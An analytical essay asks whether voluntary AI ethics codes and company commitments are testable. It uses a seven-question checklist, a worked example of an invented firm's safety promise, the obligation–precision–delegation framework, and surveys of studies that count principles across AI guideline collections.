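# Voluntary AI codes: have they become testable or stayed vague?

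## What makes a commitment testable

A voluntary AI code is a published set of principles, practices or commitments for AI that no law requires anyone to adopt. Governments, international bodies, companies, professional associations and charities have issued hundreds of them since 2016. No court enforces these codes, so much of their value depends on whether outsiders can tell if an organisation did what it promised.

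These documents mix several kinds of statement. A principle states a value, such as fairness or transparency, without naming a particular act. A code of conduct describes practices that a whole class of organisations should follow, for example everyone who builds large models. A commitment is a named party's statement that it will do something. ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* reported that in October 2023 the G7 group of wealthy democracies agreed, on the same day, a set of guiding principles and a separate voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. A document titled "commitments" can still consist largely of values. Organisations are still issuing both statements of value and dated promises. In the first week of December 2026, the Ditchley Foundation announced a set of human values for AI with no regulatory aim, in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles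 on AI* (2026), while six AI companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

### The seven questions

A commitment is testable if an outsider could tell, from evidence they can obtain, whether the party kept it. Seven questions help identify where a commitment's wording fails this test.

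1. Who acts? A named company can break a promise. "The industry" cannot, because each member can point at the others.
2. What do they do? Publishing, hiring and deleting are acts that leave traces. "Support", "prioritise" and "strive" describe an attitude, and a company can hold an attitude without doing anything.
3. To which systems? A company may run dozens of models, some of which never reach the public. A promise about "our most advanced models" leaves the company free to decide later which ones those are.
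4. By when? A promise with no date is never late. Repeated duties, such as reporting, need an interval as well.
5. To what threshold? This asks how much is enough: how many tests, what score, what rate of failure.
6. Shown by what evidence? Much of what AI companies promise happens where no outsider can see it, so something has to come out that outsiders can read. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored companies on promises they had made to the US government in 2023. They argue that companies should disclose how they meet their commitments without waiting for a request, and that others should be able to verify the disclosures.
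7. Judged by whom? Somebody other than the company has to look at the evidence and pronounce the promise kept or broken. An auditor or a regulator could do it. So could any reader, if the evidence is public and the threshold plain.

Few commitments need a full answer to all seven questions. For example, an invented company, Larkfield, might promise to publish its safety policy by 1 March. That promise needs no threshold, the published page is the evidence, and anyone with a browser can check whether the company kept it.

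### One promise, four versions

Suppose that Larkfield begins with the sentence that most companies could sign:

> We will develop AI responsibly.

No outsider could catch Larkfield breaking this. "We" may mean the company, its researchers or the whole trade, and the sentence names no act. Even after a disaster Larkfield could reply that it had behaved responsibly given what it knew. Now give the sentence an actor and an act:

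> Larkfield will test its models for the ability to break into computer systems.

An outsider has something to ask about. If Larkfield admits that it has never run such a test, that looks bad, though the company can still answer that the tests are coming. And a single test of a single old model arguably satisfies the wording. A scope and a date close both of those exits:

> Before the day it releases any model to the public, Larkfield will test whether the model can break into computer systems.

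From the company's own announcements an outsider can now draw up a list of released models and ask, for each one, whether a test came first. One untested release breaks the promise. But ten questions put to the model on a Friday afternoon would count as a test, and Larkfield could release a model that broke into everything. It could also simply assert that the tests took place. The last version adds a threshold, evidence and a judge:

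> Before the day of release, Larkfield will run a named public set of 200 hacking exercises on every model it offers to the public. It will not release a model that completes more than 20. On the day of release, it will publish the full logs and give a named university laboratory the access it needs to rerun the exercises and publish its own verdict.

An outsider can check this promise by counting the completed exercises in a released model's logs, since 19 is within the limit and 21 is over it. If Larkfield doesn't publish the logs on the promised day, it has broken the promise, whatever they would have shown. The laboratory's rerun is a check against altered logs. The promise still covers only models offered to the public, so Larkfield could use a dangerous model inside its own offices without breaking it. The wording also doesn't establish that 20 is a sensible limit.

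### Ambiguity, generality, vagueness and missing detail

Critics tend to call any weak sentence in a code "vague". The word lumps together several things that call for different cures.

An ambiguous expression has two or more distinct meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of "bat", which can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. In an AI code, "the board will sanction early releases" might mean that the board will approve them or punish them. The author can fix this by stating the intended meaning.

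A term is general when it covers many different things. Lanius, in *Has Vagueness Really No Function in Law?*, gives the example of "person", which covers children, retirees and pianists. "Every model that Larkfield has trained" is also general, since it includes a chess program as well as a chatbot, but a reader can still tell which models it covers. Generality is not a defect in a commitment, because a broad promise is easier to break than a narrow one, and a single exception is enough to break it.

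Vague wording has borderline cases that the text gives no way to settle. Under a commitment to "appropriate safeguards", a filter that stops every dangerous request is presumably appropriate and one that stops none is not, but the wording doesn't settle whether one that stops nine in ten is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes such cases from those that are unclear only because people lack information, as when a mother cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese and works out his body mass index. In a vague case, no inquiry would help, because the question itself is incomplete. More testing might show that Larkfield's filter really stops eight dangerous requests in ten, but not whether that rate is appropriate. Somebody has to draw a line, either the drafters beforehand by writing a threshold or a judge afterwards by deciding the case.

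Missing detail is a separate problem. Soames (2010) gives an example in *What Vagueness and Inconsistency Tell Us About Interpretation*. He told a benefits officer that both his children were over 21, and the officer called this too vague because some children stay eligible for insurance until 26. "Over 21" has few borderline cases, but the answer left out the ages the officer needed. Similarly, the words in "Larkfield will publish a safety report" are clear enough, but the commitment gives no date.

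Soames adds that whether a remark is detailed enough depends on what the listener is trying to find out, and that exact figures don't guarantee it. If he had given the officer a minimum age for his children in nanoseconds, the reply would have been precise but no more useful than the original. AI codes can have the same problem. A company could report exactly 41,312 hours of safety testing, and readers would still learn almost nothing about whether its model is dangerous.

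Real codes usually combine these faults. Wang and colleagues describe the wording of the 2023 White House commitments as "often vague" and say the steps needed to satisfy them are unclear, which is mainly a complaint about missing detail. The type of fault matters when scoring a company. If detail is missing, the scorer has to supply the date or the scope, and the company can fairly object that it never promised that.

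No drafter can remove vagueness altogether. In Larkfield's longest promise, a preview for fifty chosen customers is a borderline case of offering a model to the public. Lanius distinguishes the borderline cases that somebody could imagine, which are endless for nearly every word, from those that really turn up. A drafter can cut down the real ones, and for checking a code those are the ones that count. (Whether a law or a code can gain from keeping some vagueness is a separate dispute.)

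### Testable, important, enforceable

A promise can score high on the seven questions without being important. "Larkfield will publish its AI principles in twelve languages by 1 March" passes easily but would make nobody safer. "Larkfield will never lose control of a system that it has built" concerns one of the gravest risks, but an outsider could hardly ever confirm it. At best, the outsider might learn of a breach, possibly too late. Security promises are also hard to check, because a company that published every detail of its defences would help thieves. A company that wants a good record therefore has a reason to promise small, visible things, so anyone who counts testable commitments should also consider what they cover.

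A commitment can be testable without being enforceable, since a precise promise may carry no legal consequences. Vague laws, meanwhile, can still be enforced in court. The usual framework for separating the two properties comes from international relations. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) grades rules and agreements on three dimensions that can vary independently.

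Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds the parties. It is highest when the rule sets an unconditional duty in language that shows an intent to be bound, and lowest when the parties explicitly state that they don't intend to be bound. Softer treaty language falls in between, as in the articles of the International Monetary Fund, which ask members only to "endeavor" to adopt certain policies. Abbott and colleagues hold that legal obligation differs in kind from purely moral obligation. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) described the accord that technology companies signed in September 2026 as "morally binding", which puts it low on this scale.

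Precision is the degree to which a rule unambiguously specifies what the parties must do. Rules range from those that leave only narrow questions of interpretation, through those that allow broad discretion, to those so general that nobody can determine whether conduct complies. Untestable commitments belong to this last group. Abbott and colleagues also warn that more precise rules do not always constrain behavior more. If drivers normally go 50 miles per hour and take "slowly" to mean 10 less than usual, "drive slowly" will slow them down more than a limit of 55.

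Delegation is how much authority the parties give a third party to interpret the rules, apply them and settle disputes. It ranges from political bargaining, the lowest level, to courts that issue binding decisions, the highest.

The table places some laws and agreements from their article beside Larkfield's promises.

| Text | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US statute that caps emissions of a pollutant | high | high | high |
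| Sherman Act, the US antitrust law | high | low | high |
| Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West accord on security and cooperation | low | moderate | low |
| "We will develop AI responsibly" | low | lowest | none |
| Larkfield's promise with limit, logs and laboratory | low | high | low: the laboratory can publish a verdict but cannot compel anything |

The Sherman Act shows why vague wording does less damage in a statute than in a voluntary code. Its ban on "conspiracies in restraint of trade" would score poorly on the seven questions, but courts and agencies have had the authority to interpret it, and their precedents have made its meaning increasingly exact. Abbott and colleagues observe that where no such authority exists, loose norms are usually interpreted by the actors they are meant to govern. A company that promises "appropriate safeguards" without naming a judge therefore decides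 for itself what the promise means.

The seven questions cover precision and, through the question about the judge, part of delegation. They deliberately leave out obligation so that the same test can be applied to a company's blog post and a section of a statute.

In the narrow sense, "soft law" means norms that are meant to guide conduct but that no court or regulator can enforce as they stand. Most voluntary AI codes fit this definition. A binding rule, by contrast, is a legal duty with a penalty or other legal consequence for breach. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) uses "soft" more widely, for arrangements that are weaker on any of the three dimensions, so a vaguely worded binding treaty also counts as soft.

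### Agreement on themes and agreement on conduct

People who compare AI codes often report that the codes are converging. This may mean convergence on themes, where the codes list the same values or topics, or convergence on conduct, where they specify the same actions in enough detail to check.

Themes are easy to compare because a reader can set the headings side by side. In Australia, the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix* does this for several sets of principles. Australia's principles have eight headings and the European Commission's ethics guidelines have seven. The two are close in theme, since both cover well-being, fairness, privacy, safety or robustness, transparency and accountability in slightly different words. Of the two, only Australia's has a heading for contestability, meaning a process for challenging outcomes.

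Headings alone don't specify conduct. Under "transparency", one developer might tell users that they are talking to a machine, while another might publish a list of its training data. Showing that two codes converge on conduct means applying the seven questions to each and checking that both require the same act, for the same systems, at the same point and to a similar threshold. A quicker test is to take one action, such as releasing a model that no outsider has tested, and ask whether it would breach both codes. Counting shared headings can also miss agreement, as when two codes require an identical test before release but one lists it under "safety" and the other under "accountability".

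## 2016 to 2020: principles multiply and agree on themes

A few statements of principle for AI and robots existed before 2016. A British research council published principles of robotics in 2011, and the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines adopted an ethics policy in 2015. The number then rose quickly. The Partnership on AI, whose members include Amazon, Google and IBM, issued its tenets in 2016, and the Future of Life Institute, a US charity, published the Asilomar AI Principles in 2017. Google, SAP, Sony, OpenAI and the leaders of the G7 followed in 2018. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the government of Dubai had principles by 2019, and the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life had some by 2020. Jessica Fjeld, who led one of the first comparisons, remembers hearing of a new set "every other day" in early 2018 (*Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI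 Ethical Principles*, Berkman Klein Center, 2020).

Two sets of AI principles from 2019 had government backing. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, and 42 countries adopted the principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states.

Even the better-known texts do poorly on the seven questions. One Asilomar principle is that an "arms race in lethal autonomous weapons" should be avoided, but it doesn't specify who should avoid it. Under the OECD principles, AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe" and pose no "unreasonable" safety risk, but the principles set no threshold for what counts as unreasonable. The EU guidelines use a firmer verb in stating that user autonomy "must be central to the system's functionality". Even so, an outsider couldn't inspect a system to determine whether autonomy was central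 to it.

### Eighty-four documents, eleven principles

By 2019 there were enough of these texts for researchers to ask whether they agreed. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, made the most thorough early attempt to find out. No database of AI guidelines existed, so they collected 84 eligible documents themselves. They found 27 through four web pages that listed AI ethics resources, and 28 more by searching Google for six phrases, such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", and checking up to 200 results for each. They found another 17 by following up references in the documents they already had, and 12 by watching for new publications until 23 April 2019.

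A document qualified if an institution had issued it, its title or description referred to AI, and it expressed a moral preference for some course of action. It also had to be in English, German, French, Italian or Greek. Companies issued 19 of the 84 documents and government agencies issued 18. The United States and the United Kingdom accounted for more than a third. No African or South American country had a document of its own in the collection.

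One researcher read the texts and manually attached short labels to the relevant passages. Of the 3,457 labels, 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers then sorted those labels into families and arrived at eleven principles. Later studies used software to analyze larger collections.

| Principle | Documents, out of 84 | Some of the terms in the family |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, communication, disclosure |
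| Justice and fairness | 68 | equality, non-discrimination, diversity, redress |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | safety, security, precaution |
| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability, acting with integrity |
| Privacy | 47 | personal or private information |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 | well-being, peace, common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | consent, choice, empowerment |
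| Trust | 28 | trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | social security, cohesion |

No principle appeared in every document, but the first five each appeared in more than half. Jobin and colleagues saw agreement emerging on those five.

A closer reading of the same texts found much less agreement. The documents differed on what the principles meant, why they mattered, which issues, domains or actors they applied to, and how to put them into practice. "Harm" meant discrimination in some texts and bodily injury in others. Most texts presented transparency as a way to reduce harm, some cited legal reasons or trust, and a few connected it with democracy. Some documents placed responsibility on developers, others on designers, "institutions" or "industry". Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main advocates of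 audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. The texts also left open which principle should take priority when two conflict. For example, a developer who gathers more data about minorities to make a system fairer may give those people less control over their data.

The table therefore shows only that the documents converge on themes. A document counts towards transparency if it contains a passage from anywhere in that family of terms, so a company's promise to "communicate openly" about AI counts the same as a regulator's call to publish source code. The figure of 73 means that 87 per cent of the documents mentioned something in the family. The closer reading found that they mostly didn't require the same acts. Ienca and Vayena (2020) mapped the field again for the Council of Europe a year later and still found apparent agreement that AI should be ethical, alongside debate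 about what that requires.

The collection also includes a British House of Lords committee report and a US government research plan, and neither is a code that anyone could sign up to. So the counts are better evidence of the words people used about AI than of what they had promised.

### Do other samples give the same result?

*Principled Artificial Intelligence*, published by Fjeld and colleagues in January 2020, compared 36 prominent documents and sorted their principles by hand into eight themes: privacy, accountability, safety and security, transparency and explainability, fairness and non-discrimination, human control of technology, professional responsibility, and the promotion of human values. Fairness and non-discrimination appeared in all 36, and the more recent documents tended to cover all eight themes. This agreement looks stronger than what Jobin and colleagues found, but a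 small set of prominent documents is likely to be more uniform than the results of a wider search, and principles can easily fit under broad themes.

Hagendorff (2020), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, was more selective about what to count. He took 22 major guidelines, leaving out texts more than five years old, most company policies, and most documents about a single country. He checked them for 22 issues, normally counting an issue only if the guideline discussed it in at least a paragraph, but he relaxed this rule for short texts that only mentioned issues briefly. Privacy and fairness were the most common, counted in 18 guidelines each, followed by accountability in 17, and transparency, safety and the common good in 16 each. Explainability, which Jobin and colleagues had included in transparency, was a separate issue here and was counted in only 10.

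The ranking of themes therefore depends on the sample and on how the researcher draws the categories. Privacy ties for first in Hagendorff's table but comes fifth in the earlier one. The agreement on themes is still a fairly solid finding, because the five themes that lead the earlier count also rank near the top of his, even though he used a different sample and a stricter rule.

Hagendorff's explanation is that the most popular issues are those for which engineers have technical fixes or could develop them, such as software that measures bias. Issues without such fixes got little attention. Only two of the 22 guidelines dealt with the hidden resources and labor behind AI, such as energy and low-paid data labeling, three with protection for whistleblowers, and none with industry funding of university AI research. Nearly all the guidelines suggested that technical solutions existed, but only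 two gave any technical explanation, and those gave little. Length made no obvious difference, although Microsoft's principles ran to 75 words and one edition of *Ethically Aligned Design*, from the engineering association IEEE, ran to 108,092.

### One word, several acts

Transparency was the most common principle, but Jobin and colleagues found that the documents varied greatly in what developers should disclose. The items included that AI is in use, its source code, the evidence for using it, its limitations, who is responsible for it, and how much money has been invested in it.

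Individual codes show how far apart these are. The first three rows below use the codes' own wording. The rest use wording from *Artificial intelligence ethics guidelines for developers and users*, in which Ryan and Stahl restated the content of many codes as instructions.

| Code | Wording | What a developer would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| British principles of robotics, 2011 | "their machine nature should be transparent" | make it plain to people that they are dealing with a machine |
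| Principles for Accountable Algorithms, 2016 | explanations "in non-technical terms" | explain decisions to lay people |
| Asilomar AI Principles, 2017 | if a system causes harm, "it should be possible to ascertain why" | keep records that an investigator could use |
| IBM, 2017 | openness about "their aim for using AI, benefits and harms" | publish a statement of purpose and expected effects |
| American Medical Association, 2018 | decisions "reproducible by external auditors" | let outsiders rerun the system |
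| CERNA, a French research ethics commission, 2018 | data traceable to "where, how and when it was captured" | keep a history of the data |

These acts are largely independent, so two banks could do different ones and both truthfully describe themselves as committed to transparency. Suppose one bank uses a chatbot that introduces itself as a machine and then turns down a loan without any record of how it decided. That bank has met the British principle but would fail the American Medical Association's. The other bank keeps perfect records for its auditors but never tells applicants that software scored them. It would pass the auditors' test but could still deceive its customers.

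Some of the differences affect who can check whether a code is being followed. Anyone can open a chatbot and see whether it identifies itself, but confirming that a decision is reproducible takes an auditor with access. A company can publish its aims without giving anyone a way to tell whether they are its real ones. In 2017 the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, recommended that fields such as health care and criminal justice reconsider using systems that nobody can interpret. A hospital that followed this advice might have to give up a system, whereas following the other codes would mean publishing or storing something.

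### From principles to instructions

Ryan and Stahl analysed 91 guidelines, 82 of them from Jobin and colleagues' collection, to find out what developers and organisations should do to follow them. They kept the same eleven principles, grouped the more specific advice under each, and rewrote it as statements of what "AI organisations" should do. Transparency alone has eight sub-headings, from explainability to disclosure. Ryan and Stahl say that they were mapping the advice, and that they don't endorse all of it or vouch for its consistency.

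The result is far more concrete than a list of values. Here are three of their instructions, in paraphrase, put to the seven questions.

Under one principle, AI organisations should keep a record of how their systems reach "certain decisions" and be able to repeat those decisions when an auditor wants to check them. Both acts leave evidence, and the principle implies that someone will judge it. But the phrase "certain decisions" lets organisations choose which ones to include, there is no deadline, and nobody has said who the auditor is or how closely a repeated decision must match the original.

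Another principle is that organisations should regularly review whether their algorithms are interpretable and fit for purpose. "Regularly" could mean weekly or once every five years, and the organisation could do the review itself and keep the result private. An outsider would have almost no way to check whether it had complied.

The best of the three is that end users should be able to tell that they are interacting with an AI system and not a human. The required act is clear, it applies to systems that interact with users at the moment of interaction, and any user can check it. There may be borderline cases, such as a notice in small print, but a chatbot that claims to be human would plainly fail. However, the sentence is general guidance about what organisations ought to do, and no organisation has promised to follow it. If Larkfield, the invented company from the previous section, adopted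 it as its own, outsiders would have a testable commitment.

So most of the guidance fails the checklist, though less badly than the principles it came from, and a few items lack only a named actor. However, some of the added detail comes from Ryan and Stahl's restatement, not from the original principles. The Asilomar principle on an arms race in autonomous weapons named no actor, but in their version AI organisations should aim to avoid one. That is a reasonable reading, but the people who endorsed the original never agreed to it.

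Ryan and Stahl write that being told to do X "is not helpful, if one does not know how to do X", and they want somebody to match the instructions to the growing number of practical tools for AI ethics. They also expect guidance to have little practical effect while it remains aspirational, and suggest strengthening it through standards, company governance and legislation.

### How many codes had any enforcement?

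AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit organisation, kept a public list of AI guidelines and recorded whether anyone could enforce them. *In the realm of paper tigers* (Haas and Gießler, April 2020) reported that only ten of more than 160 guidelines, about 6 per cent, had practical enforcement mechanisms. Haas and Gießler judged most of the documents to be vaguely worded. Companies tended to make voluntary commitments, while public bodies mainly made recommendations for administrators.

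AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* (2020) used a generous standard for enforcement. It classed a guideline as a "binding agreement" if the organisation behind it had some means of penalising non-compliance. A company qualified if it had an ethics board or ombudsperson that could receive complaints and at least question its decisions. A "voluntary commitment" specified no consequences, and a "recommendation" was addressed to somebody else, such as a charity's list of demands for governments.

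The archived version of the list has 167 entries, and AlgorithmWatch labels eight of them binding. Several of the eight have little to do with voluntary self-restraint. They include the Canadian government's directive on automated decision-making, which binds its own departments, and White House guidance to US agencies on how to regulate AI. Another is Google's external advisory council on AI, which Google dissolved in April 2019, little more than a week after announcing it. The eight also include the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computer scientists. The ACM can expel members who break its rules, but programmers don't need to be members to work.

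Among codes in the sense used here, the share with real enforcement was therefore probably lower than 6 per cent. The figure is low partly because AlgorithmWatch also collected documents such as charities' lists of demands, which would not normally include penalties. But most of the company codes on the list were voluntary commitments, and those had no stated consequences either.

### Why principles work better in medicine

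The agreement on themes encouraged a comparison with medicine, which suggested that broad principles might guide programmers as they guide doctors. Doctors and medical ethicists have long worked with four principles (respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice), and the AI codes contained similar ones. The EU's expert group, for example, proposed respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability.

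Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that they probably can't, because medicine relies on four things that AI development lacks.

The most basic is a common aim. Doctors and patients both want the patient to be well, even when they disagree about treatment, and a doctor has a legal, or fiduciary, duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient. Their companies owe their main duties to shareholders, and the people a system affects may never have chosen to use it.

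Medicine also has a long professional history. The American Medical Association wrote its first code in 1847 and has revised it many times. Abuses forced some of the larger changes in medical ethics. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report responded to the Tuskegee Syphilis Study. AI developers come from many disciplines and share no comparable record of what counts as good or negligent work.

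Medicine also has methods for turning principles into practice. Hospitals have ethics committees, institutional policies and precedents from earlier cases, so doctors seldom have to reason directly from "justice". An AI developer who starts from "fairness" must first derive a norm and then a technical requirement, and Mittelstadt points out that each step needs its own justification. Agreement on fairness doesn't show that a particular requirement is the right one.

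He calls fairness and dignity "essentially contested concepts", meaning that people can reasonably interpret them in conflicting ways because they hold different political and philosophical beliefs. One person may think a lending system is fair if it applies the same cut-off score to everyone, and another only if it approves similar shares of each ethnic group. Both could sign a code that promises "fair" AI, even though they disagree about which standard to use and not just about borderline cases. More precise measurement won't settle that disagreement.

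The last difference is accountability. A negligent doctor can be sued for malpractice or lose their licence. In most countries nobody needs a licence to build AI, and Mittelstadt notes that the professional bodies for computing can do little beyond expelling a member. He cites a meta-analysis of research on unethical behaviour at work, which found that codes had no discernible effect unless organisations enforced them and built them into their culture.

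Hagendorff describes an experiment with software developers that supports the same conclusion. McNamara and colleagues gave 63 students and 105 professionals ethical dilemmas from software work. Some saw the ACM's code of ethics and some didn't, and there was no statistically significant difference between their answers on any dilemma. A sample of this size could miss a small effect, and reading a code once isn't the same as working for an employer who enforces it. Still, the result suggests that publishing principles is not enough to change engineers' decisions.

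Mittelstadt considers two objections. The first is that doctors work under commercial pressure too, since hospitals must balance their budgets and private firms develop many new treatments. He replies that strict regulation stops those pressures from overriding patients' interests, whereas AI regulation was patchy. The second is that AI developers could draft stronger professional standards. He accepts that they could, but expects it to be hard because large international teams build the systems, no single member may understand the whole, and a developer may never find out whom a design choice harmed.

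Ryan and Stahl respond directly to Mittelstadt's worry that broad principles create an appearance of consensus and hide the hard questions in the details. They hope that setting out those details will partly address this concern. Their list of things for developers to consider does help with the lack of methods. By their own account, though, it doesn't resolve conflicts between principles, and it gives nobody the power to penalise a company.

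AlgorithmWatch gives a different reason to take guidelines seriously, despite its own findings on enforcement. It argues that they influence which problems researchers work on and what people expect of the technology. Its example is algorithmic bias, which companies and institutions had begun to discuss almost by default when they introduced AI systems. This effect is real, and checking only whether promises are testable would miss it. But it is again an effect on what people talk about, and we can't tell from it how many companies measured the bias in their systems or withdrew a system because of it.

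Time alone wouldn't give AI developers the equivalent of a patient or a licence, even though AI had only had codes for a few years and medicine has had them since 1847. To fill gaps of that kind, Mittelstadt proposes binding and visible accountability structures, independent ethical audits, and possibly licences for developers of high-risk systems such as police facial recognition. He doesn't dismiss principles altogether, and writes that the approach could count as a success if work on AI ethics led to a unified regulatory framework with clear duties towards users and the people whose data the systems process. Hagendorff was more doubtful about that route because he thought companies' codes discouraged legislators from making binding law.

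## What text analysis can and cannot show

In the early comparisons of AI codes, people read every document and labelled its contents by hand, as Jobin and colleagues did with 84 of them. This was slow, so as the codes multiplied, researchers first enlarged their teams and then turned to software. Nearly all of these studies measure which subjects the codes mention. Separate research on privacy policies and companies' climate reports measures how vague or specific the wording is.

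Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, hand-labelled 112 documents from 25 countries for the presence or absence of 25 ethical concepts. They found meaningful differences between governments, companies and non-governmental organisations, although other studies had suggested that a global consensus was emerging.

### The form of 200 documents

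Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2024), in *Worldwide AI Ethics*, went up to 200 documents from 37 countries. They merged two public lists, one of them AlgorithmWatch's inventory, and searched the web for more. Ten researchers each read a share of the documents and noted every principle along with the words that defined it. One team member then reviewed all 200 and merged similar principles into 17 groups:

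- accountability
- doing good and avoiding harm
- children's rights
- dignity and human rights
- diversity and inclusion
- freedom and autonomy
- education
- human-centredness
- intellectual property
- fairness
- labour rights
- cooperation and open source
- privacy
- reliability and safety
- sustainability
- transparency
- truthfulness

The most common were much the same as in the earlier studies, with reliability and safety now among them at 78 per cent.

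The study's coding of form is more useful for judging promises than the rest of it. The team recorded what kind of content each document had, what kind of regulation it proposed, and whether that regulation would be binding. The counts below are numbers of documents, calculated from the study's percentages.

| What the team recorded | Category | Documents, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Content (categories can overlap) | states norms or principles | 192 |
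| | defines the technology it is about | 111 |
| | offers practical tools | 4 |
| Form of regulation (one per document) | recommendations to others | 112 |
| | self-regulation or voluntary commitment | 48 |
| | regulation by a government | 40 |
| Legal force (categories can overlap) | non-binding guidelines | 196 |
| | binding rules | 9 |

In more than half of the documents, the issuer was advising others and promised nothing itself. Only 48 documents took the form of self-regulation or a voluntary commitment, and only these could contain commitments in the sense used here.

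The 40 documents under government regulation included governments' non-binding guidance as well as calls for law. Just nine documents proposed binding rules. Such proposals were rare even among documents from governments, which alone can make law. Corrêa and colleagues found them in only 18.7 per cent of government documents. Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom produced two thirds of the binding proposals.

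A "practical" document gave developers a tool, such as a self-assessment questionnaire or software for reducing bias. Only four of the 200 documents qualified, though the sample probably makes such documents look rarer than they were. The team searched for phrases such as "Artificial Intelligence Principles", and a software library for testing bias is unlikely to be described that way. Tools also don't commit developers to anything. A questionnaire helps a developer who wants to behave well, but outsiders learn nothing from it unless the developer publishes the answers.

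Because the team had kept the wording of each definition, they could also examine what their counts included. They compared two definitions of transparency, each of which added one to the total for transparency. One called for "algorithmic audit", which may mean a third-party review, while the other called for people to be able to "look under the hood" and did not mention audits. Neither specified who should do the explaining.

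The age of the documents limits what anyone can conclude from the study. According to *Worldwide AI ethics*, the journal version, 129 of the 200 documents appeared between 2017 and 2019, including 61 in 2018. Doubling the sample gave a fuller picture of the same early period. Extending the series will be harder because AlgorithmWatch ran out of resources for its inventory and stopped taking submissions in April 2024.

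### Counting words and mapping topics

*Mapping AI Ethics*, which Gornet, Delarue and colleagues presented at a 2024 conference, relied on software for most of the reading. The team started with 730 documents cited in earlier surveys. They excluded documents they couldn't obtain, drafts, texts not in English, texts on other subjects, texts that made no recommendations, binding laws and technical standards, which left 436 charters and manifestos. Because people made these selections, three readers rechecked a tenth of the documents without seeing the original decisions. Their agreement was 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

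The simplest method is to count words. Across the 436 documents, "data" appeared 43,412 times, and 331 documents used it at least once. Counts like these show which subjects come up often, but they depend heavily on which words the researcher searches for. A search for fairness using the terms in Jobin and colleagues' "justice and fairness" family found the theme in 78 documents, or 18 per cent. Searching the same documents for "fairness", "algorithmic fairness" and "bias" found it in 48 per cent, and searching for any form of "fair" or "fairness" found it in 72 per cent.

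Topic clustering shows which words tend to appear together. Gornet and colleagues used software to cut the texts into short segments of fixed size and group those that shared vocabulary. This produced six clusters: two technical, two about law and policy, one about business and innovation, and one too general to label. "Must" and "shall" were typical of the law and policy clusters, while words such as "used" and "often" were typical of the technical ones. Software can therefore detect the language of obligation, but it would group "AI must be fair" with other "must" sentences even though it doesn't require any particular act.

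Repeating the clustering on just the 257 documents that mentioned transparency didn't change the clusters. Engineers, regulators and businesses all used the word, so its presence did little to distinguish one kind of document from another.

A semantic graph draws the same sort of information as a network. Each point is a phrase of two to five words, and a line joins two phrases that occur together more often than chance would explain. If one phrase appears in 100 of 1,000 passages and another in 50, they would appear together in about five by chance, so a line would join them if they shared 30. In the resulting network, "artificial intelligence" was the main link between a group of phrases about techniques and another about governance.

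The team drew a second network that gave more weight to distinctive phrases. The usual formula, TF-IDF, multiplies the number of times a term appears in a document by log(N/n), where N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the term. A term found in every document gets a weight of zero, because log 1 is 0. In a collection of 436 documents, a term found in ten of them weighs more than ten times as much per use as one found in 72 per cent of them. "Human rights" and "human dignity" dropped out of the second network, and "data protection" became more prominent. Fairness, ethics and explainability were also absent, because they were so common across the documents. The technical phrases were close to one another in this network and far from the vocabulary of business and regulation.

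*Consensus and Gaps in AI Ethics*, a 2026 preprint, combines a count with a newer kind of topic model and covers 200 guidelines from 2014 to 2022. It reports transparency in 82.5 per cent of them, reliability in 78.0 per cent and fairness in 75.5 per cent. Labour rights appear in 19.5 per cent and children's rights in 6 per cent (12 documents).

Those percentages come from checking for 17 principles fixed in advance. The topic model, BERTopic, finds themes without anyone choosing them beforehand. It uses a language model to turn each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, then groups the lists and labels each group with its most distinctive words. The preprint found more emphasis on data protection in Europe, on corporate commitment in North America and on technology governance in Asia.

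The preprint's document count, principle count and reliability figure all match those of Corrêa and colleagues. Although one study counts 46 countries and the other 37, they probably share most or all of their texts, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other. The preprint also reports that corporate commitment grew as a theme by 2.4 per cent a year. Companies may have been promising more, or the documents may have covered companies' promises more. Either could happen without the promises becoming easier to check.

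### Scoring companies against UNESCO

A similarity score compares two texts directly. In the University of Tokyo working paper *Evaluation of Document Similarity between Corporate AI Ethics Guideline and UNESCO's AI*, Suzuki (2023) used one to measure how closely companies' guidelines matched a public standard. The standard was the 2021 *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. Suzuki considered texts from the OECD, the EU and a US standards agency, but preferred UNESCO's because it represented more of the world and was politically impartial.

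He collected guidelines from 49 technology companies and had a language model compare each one with UNESCO's ten principles. Such a model represents each passage as a list of numbers, or vector, and the usual score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the vectors. Passages with closely related meanings score near 1, and unrelated ones near 0.

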